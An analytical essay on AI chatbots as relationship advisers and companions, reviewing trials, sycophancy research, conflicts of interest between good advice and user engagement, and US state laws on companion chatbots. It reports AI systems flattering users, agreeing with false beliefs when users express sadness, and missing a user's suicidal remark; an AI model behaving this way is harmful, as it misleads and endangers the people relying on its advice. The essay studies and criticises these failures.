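A handful of trials have followed people for days or weeks after they took advice from an AI. The one closest to relationship coaching is *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025), which recruited adults who had a specific problem with their partner. Of the 258 people in the final sample, 130 had talked to Amanda for about 20 to 30 minutes and 128 had completed a writing exercise. Amanda's instructions were to listen, ask one question at a time and give no advice for at least ten exchanges, unlike a chatbot that gives a verdict at once.

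The writing exercise asked people to describe a recent disagreement, then to view it as a neutral outsider who wanted the best for everyone. It was a demanding comparison because Eli Finkel and colleagues had found in 2013 that a similar exercise, repeated every few months, stopped the usual decline in married couples' satisfaction over a year.

Two weeks later, both groups had improved by similar amounts on nearly every measure. Distress about the problem had fallen by 0.7 points in each group on a scale from 0 to 6. Relationship satisfaction, measured on a scale of just over 20 points, had risen by 0.6 points in the Amanda group and 0.4 in the writing group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that Amanda would do better than writing.

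Vowels and colleagues conclude that Amanda is effective, but their trial had no untreated group, so it cannot establish this. Users rated Amanda 4.6 out of 5 for not making them feel judged, but only 3.6 for offering new insights. The researchers never asked users' partners whether anything had changed at home. A stronger trial would recruit couples and give the chatbot to one partner in some of them. It would then ask the other partner, who need not know which group the couple was in, how the next few arguments went.

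The trial also excluded anyone who reported violence from a partner, frequent emotional abuse or recent suicidal thoughts, the people for whom bad relationship advice could be most dangerous. The researchers still found a possible safety concern in three conversations, and Amanda explored it in only one. It did not follow up when someone said they felt "like just giving up". An ordinary assistant does not screen its users this way, and advice to communicate more openly may harm someone who is afraid of their partner.

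A chatbot that challenges people's thinking may bring somewhat more lasting relief. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot designed to help people rethink their beliefs about a break-up. After a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among its users and by 7.3 points in the comparison group (*d* = 0.26), so the comparison group improved about three quarters as much without the chatbot. The chatbot's advantage had shrunk since the first week. The study measured how people felt about the relationship they had lost, so it cannot show whether they would manage the next one better.

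#### Following advice without feeling better

The largest of these trials, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), covered personal advice in general and studied 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. But these discussions gave participants no lasting advantage in wellbeing over people who had chatted casually with the AI, according to the paper's summary on the website Hugging Face.

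The advice may still have been good, because general wellbeing is too broad a measure to show whether one piece of advice worked. Someone who apologises to a colleague at a chatbot's suggestion may mend that relationship without feeling happier in general, especially within two weeks. Good advice can also make people feel worse for a while, for instance if it leads them to end an engagement. But the trial does count against the idea that a talk with an AI adviser noticeably improves people's lives. It also shows that people act on the advice, which makes its quality matter more.

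#### Effects on the people one might ask instead

Advice from AI could also change how people feel about asking each other for it. In *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind experiment on personalised chatbots, 992 people talked with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

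Comfort with asking people fell among users of two versions of the chatbot, one that knew nothing about them and one that remembered earlier conversations, but not among users of the third, which drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The researchers suggest that a chatbot that starts with a profile of its user seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend. They did not test this explanation, and only the difference in comfort with experts was statistically significant after correction. The experiment also had no group without AI, so the fall cannot be attributed to AI advice. But people were randomly assigned to the versions, so a chatbot's design may affect whether its users still want to consult anyone else.

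Flattery may have a stronger effect of this kind. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week study of Americans chosen to match the census. Over the three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions.

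The paper's title suggests one explanation, that other people start to seem like hard work. A friend who hears about a quarrel may interrupt, take the other side or want to talk about her own day. After three weeks of steady approval from a chatbot, it could feel as if she isn't listening, even if she is behaving as she always has.

When participants could choose between styles of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better. De Freitas and colleagues linked feeling understood to relief from loneliness after a single chat. A coaching app that tries to maximise this feeling may therefore leave users happier after each conversation but less satisfied with the people in their lives. The wellness app Flourish kept pointing students towards other people. Yet when Cachia and colleagues asked what using it was like,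 only 10% described an improvement in their social lives, compared with 58% who described better wellbeing in general.

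## When an adviser is also a friend

Many people use one chatbot for both advice and company. A woman might ask a companion app whether to forgive her sister, then keep chatting for an hour because she enjoys it. Whether this serves her well depends on what an adviser and a friend each owe her, and on whether one app can provide both.

### What each role owes

An adviser, such as a coach or a lawyer, helps someone decide what to do. A therapist treats mental distress. Friends care about each other and share part of their lives. A companion app can have duties only through its maker, since nobody can sue or discipline a program.

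| | Adviser | Therapist | Friend | Maker of a companion app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Knowledge of the subject | Training and usually a licence | None, beyond knowing the person | A product that works as advertised |
| Candour | An honest answer to the question | Honesty, at a pace the client can use | Honesty, even about things nobody asked | No deceptive claims to customers |
| Confidentiality | Depends on the profession | A legal duty, with exceptions | Loyalty, without legal force | Whatever privacy law and the company's policy require |
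| Reciprocity | None, in return for a fee | None, in return for a fee | Care and confidences in return | None |
| Referring or ending | Says when a question is beyond them | Refers clients when necessary and ends therapy that no longer helps | Suggests other help, but stays | No general duty, though some states require referral to crisis services |

Therapists and friends differ most in how they should treat the relationship ending. A therapist should be pleased when a client no longer needs her, but it would be insulting for a friend to suggest that they stop meeting because the other person seems better.

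In "Friendship and the Self" (1998), the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argue that friends let each other shape their interests and how they see themselves. A man might go to the ballet because his friend loves it. If she teases him about always having to be right, he may start to notice it himself. Cocking and Kennett reject the view that sharing secrets is what makes people friends, since a client can tell a therapist everything without the two becoming friends.

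By this standard, a companion app offers only part of a friendship. *What My AI Boyfriend Taught Me* (Marigold and Logel, 2026) describes a few weeks of chats between Marigold, who studies relationships, and "Nate", a Replika boyfriend she had paid for. Nate asked searching questions and brought up things she had said before, but never changed the subject or talked about himself. He could influence how she saw herself, but had no interests of his own, such as a love of ballet, to pass on to her. This was one user's experience, and some companions do describe having hobbies and moods.

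### Why therapists avoid treating friends

Psychologists call it a dual or multiple relationship when a therapist is also the client's friend, employer or business partner. Under the American Psychological Association's ethics code, psychologists should avoid one if it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgement or effectiveness, or to exploit or harm the client. The code bans sex with current clients outright, but not every overlap. For example, the only psychologist in a small town may have to treat her child's teacher.

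Such rules protect the therapist's judgement and the client's freedom. A therapist who wants to keep a friendship may put off telling a client that he drinks too much. The client may hide a relapse to avoid disappointing a friend, or accept an explanation of his behaviour that he thinks is wrong.

As far as anyone knows, a chatbot has no friendship of its own to protect, but its maker has a commercial interest in keeping the user. The user can also feel everything a client feels towards an adviser who is a friend, including the wish not to disappoint them.

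### The argument that the roles conflict

The case against combining the roles goes as follows:

1. Good advice is sometimes unwelcome.
2. People value a companion product, and often pay for it, because they enjoy it and want to return.
3. Its maker therefore has a reason to favour replies that users enjoy, even when a less enjoyable reply would be better advice.
4. Someone who asks for advice relies on getting the better advice.
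5. So the maker of a product that fills both roles has a conflict of interest.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments provide good evidence for the first premise, since participants preferred the chatbot that told them they were right. The argument depends most on the third premise, because a company's reason to please users affects the advice only if it influences how the company trains or instructs the model.

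Suppose a company scores possible replies out of ten for quality and for enjoyment. A candid reply gets 9 for quality and 4 for enjoyment, while a soothing one gets 5 and 8. If *w* is the weight the company gives to enjoyment, the totals are

candid: 9(1 − *w*) + 4*w* = 9 − 5*w*

soothing: 5(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 5 + 3*w*.

The candid reply wins as long as *w* is below 0.5. A company can therefore give enjoyment considerable weight without making this advice worse, but a small increase from 0.45 to 0.55 would reverse the result, and users couldn't see the change. When the best advice is also the most enjoyable, the weight makes no difference.

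The conclusion is therefore that the pressure is always present, which doesn't mean that every answer is bad. A financial adviser who earns commission may still recommend the right pension. When Marigold complained about a co-worker who never listened to others, Nate sympathised, but also asked what made her say so. Marigold and Logel describe Nate as "totally on her side" in this exchange, though his question could have led her to reconsider.

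### Caring friends, paid therapists and better pricing

Friends often give the best advice because they care, which shows that the roles of friend and adviser can go together. Caring improves a friend's advice partly by making her willing to be unpopular. She may tell a man that his business plan is hopeless, even if he will resent her for a month. An app's caring manner alone does not give users this benefit unless its maker accepts that some of them will be upset and cancel.

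Friends can also give bad advice because they care. A friend who would miss someone might discourage him from taking a job abroad. In a later paper, Cocking and Kennett argued that being a good friend can even lead a person to do wrong. People can protect themselves from bad advice by asking more than one friend.

Therapists also rely on warmth and earn more when clients return. Christoph Flückiger and colleagues (2018) pooled 295 studies and found that clients with a stronger working alliance with their therapist tended to do better (*r* = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation in outcomes). But an alliance includes agreement on the goals of therapy and how to reach them, as well as warmth.

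Therapists have a financial conflict of interest, which is why their profession has rules about it. The American Psychological Association's code requires psychologists to end therapy when the client clearly no longer needs it or is not likely to benefit, and a licensing board can investigate complaints. A therapist with a waiting list also loses little when one client leaves. A subscription company can serve additional customers cheaply, so it has no waiting list and loses revenue with every cancellation.

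Makers could reduce the conflict by changing how they are paid. A health service might pay them a fixed sum, or pay more if users' relationships improved. A company could also reward its chatbot for candour during training or, like the makers of Flourish, keep pointing users towards other people. These changes weaken the argument, which depends on the maker gaining when users enjoy the app. But a health service may look at usage figures when it decides whether to renew, and payment by results requires measuring the results, which Meeno, for example, does not appear to have done.

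Pricing also doesn't solve the problem on the user's side. Even if a charity offers the app for free, a man who loves his AI companion may follow its advice out of love, or pretend to have followed it.

### The argument tested on real conversations

Nguyen and colleagues analysed chats that include useful test cases. They describe 12 users of Character.AI and Replika in detail, but these users are not typical, because all were selected for signs of harm in their transcripts.

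Two users confided in a Character.AI persona called "Psychologist". One discussed conflicts with a boyfriend and wanted help with supportive messages, schoolwork and housing. The other asked why a girl he liked had started treating him differently. The persona suggested that he tell her how he felt and keep a journal.

This is sensible advice that a friend might have given. The main problem is the name "psychologist", since nobody has taken on a psychologist's duties. The second user later asked whether he should just keep living as he had been. A psychologist would probably have helped him answer that for himself, and had a duty to consider whether he still needed her.

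A third user consulted "Ella Dating Coach" after cheating on a partner. Rather than flattering her, the coach encouraged her to give the partner space and to consider whether she had changed enough not to do it again. Suppose she had then started thanking Ella every evening and missing it at weekends. The thanks would not be a problem, since people often thank those who help them. But Ella's role would change once she started coming back for its company, and its maker would benefit whether or not it had planned this.

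Such a drift would be easy to miss on Character.AI, where far more people describe their chatbot as a friend or partner than say they use it mainly for companionship. A human coach who noticed the drift would be expected to raise it.

One woman's case shows the conflict most clearly. She asked a character called Gackt for advice about her boyfriend, and at one point proposed that she and Gackt date instead. An adviser who might replace the boyfriend is badly placed to say whether she should leave him. Yet Gackt was often harsh and repeatedly blamed her difficulties on her own emotional patterns. She felt accused but continued to confide in it. A companion can therefore keep a user without flattering her, but its advice isn't necessarily good just because she dislikes hearing it.

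The best counterexample to the argument is Lexa, an AI companion that urged its user to talk to other people. The user was upset about her stepfather's behaviour and her mother's failure to support her. Lexa took her side, but also helped her consider other points of view. She did confide in others, and said it helped. If Lexa's maker had a reason to discourage her from doing so, that reason did not determine the advice.

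Nguyen and colleagues cite the user's thanks to Lexa as an example of dependency, which seems harsh, since people also thank friends who have comforted them. A more serious problem arose when Lexa recommended a therapist and she replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself. A referral helps only if the person can get the care. The user also told Lexa that she would always love it. Her affection may have made her readier to take Lexa's advice, whether good or bad.

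### Whether warmth costs accuracy

A friendlier chatbot might be a worse adviser even if its maker had no commercial motive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models, from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, without changing the facts, and then trained each model on the results.

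The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes the rewriting instructions. Replies were to be written "as if speaking directly to a trusted friend" and to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings. The models were thus learning a manner close to that of a companion app.

The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The table shows how many more errors the warm versions made.

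| What the user's message contained | Extra errors in the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |
| The question and deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |

In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary are well above the overall average of 7.4, so they presumably describe the worst combinations of model and task.

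Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the warm models' extra errors. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to increase errors, but by less and not in every case.

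Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and also trained a version of each on ChatGPT's original replies, with their tone unchanged. These versions often lost at least as much accuracy as the warm ones. On the misconceptions test, for example, Llama's score fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. Across the four tests that both teams used, the warm model did better than the one trained on the original replies in seven of 12 comparisons, worse in four and equally well in one.

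This is a serious challenge, because unaltered replies are a more neutral comparison than cold ones. Training a model to give short, direct answers might itself prevent some errors, which would make warmth look worse than it is. But Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, whose performance may drop more after any retraining. They also used multiple-choice versions of the misconceptions and medical tests, which leave little room for a friendly tone to affect the answer. And they did not compare training on warm and unaltered replies using messages from sad users, where Ibrahim and colleagues had found the largest gap. Repeating the training on unaltered replies with the larger models, and testing them on messages that express sadness and wrong beliefs, would help to settle the question.

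Shi and colleagues' results suggest that warmth reduces accuracy most when a developer applies it to everything. An instruction to be warm in all replies cut GPT-4o mini's trivia score from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts avoided the loss. The effect of warmth also depends on the model. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 models more or less agreeable personalities and found that the more agreeable personalities were more sycophantic in some models but not in others.

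A developer can therefore probably build a companion that is both warm and accurate, but has to test its accuracy with the kinds of messages that unhappy users send. Most of these tests used questions with known answers, but a question such as whether to forgive a sister has none, so mistakes in the advice are harder to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that their warm models also approved of users' conduct too readily when giving personal advice.

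### Where the law draws the line

US states have begun to regulate these products but define them differently. The differences matter most for people who confide in a general-purpose assistant, because a law written for companion or therapy chatbots may not cover it.

#### Illinois: the service on offer

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The governor signed it in August 2025, according to IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), and it took effect immediately. The state's regulator can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

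Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if a session is recorded or transcribed. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

Under the Act, therapy means a service to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. An assistant that someone uses only as a confidant probably falls outside this definition, because its maker does not offer it as therapy. But "improve" is broad, so a company that advertised its assistant as a help for anxiety would risk being covered. Character.AI's "Psychologist" persona is harder to classify, because users create many of the platform's personas and the Act does not specify whether the creator or the platform would be offering the therapy.

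Therabot did well in a randomised trial, but under the Act a company could not offer Illinois residents a chatbot like it as therapy, even with professional supervision. Yet an untested companion that has much the same conversations may remain legal as long as nobody calls those conversations therapy.

#### New York: the relationship a product is designed to simulate

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws "RAISE" the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

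*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires the operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. *N.Y. General Business § 1702* (Counsel Stack, 2026) requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that.

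A general-purpose assistant may remember its users and discuss their marriages, but it meets the definition only if it is also designed to ask emotional questions unprompted. The law excludes systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, so it probably doesn't cover most assistants, even if some users confide in them. A company could bring its assistant within the law by designing it to regularly ask how the user's evening went.

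#### California: what a product is able to do

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, along with some video-game characters and voice-activated speakers. Because the definition depends on what a system can do rather than what it is meant for, the law firm ZwillGen (2025) concludes that many general-purpose models are covered. That seems right for an assistant such as ChatGPT, which many people already use socially.

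Operators must publish and follow a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services. They must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. For users they know to be minors, they must always make this disclosure, give a reminder every three hours to take a break, and take measures against sexual content. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

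In September 2026 California went further for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that a new law named after Adam Raine limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents. OpenAI supported the law. The alert could save a life, but a teenager who confides in a chatbot because of problems at home may say less once she knows her parents could be alerted.

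#### The federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their chatbots act as companions, especially for children. It asked how they test for harm, use what people tell the chatbots and make money from engagement. The companies include makers of general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps. Because the inquiry is a study, the companies must answer but face no new rules or penalties as a direct result. The FTC can use what it learns to bring a case under consumer protection law.

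The federal government may challenge the state laws in court. Nelson Mullins reports that a December 2025 executive order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws. The order does not itself cancel any state law, but it adds to the uncertainty about how long each will last in its current form.

#### A duty of loyalty

These state laws deal with crises, disclosure, children and unlicensed therapy. They do not require the makers of AI companions to put good advice ahead of users' enjoyment. Some scholars would impose that duty by making AI companies fiduciaries, legally bound to act in their users' interest as a lawyer must act in a client's.

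*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users, so a chatbot could favour an advertiser without the user knowing. A chatbot designed as a fiduciary would disclose a conflict of interest and, in serious cases, might decline to answer and explain why. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of loyalty would bar them from putting engagement ahead of users' welfare in their design choices.

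Such a duty would address the third premise of the argument, and it could cover assistants as well as companions because it depends on the user's reliance rather than the product's label. A breach would be hard to prove, because a soothing reply looks the same whether the company chose it to help the user or to keep her subscribed. A court would need to see the company's internal tests and what it rewarded in training.
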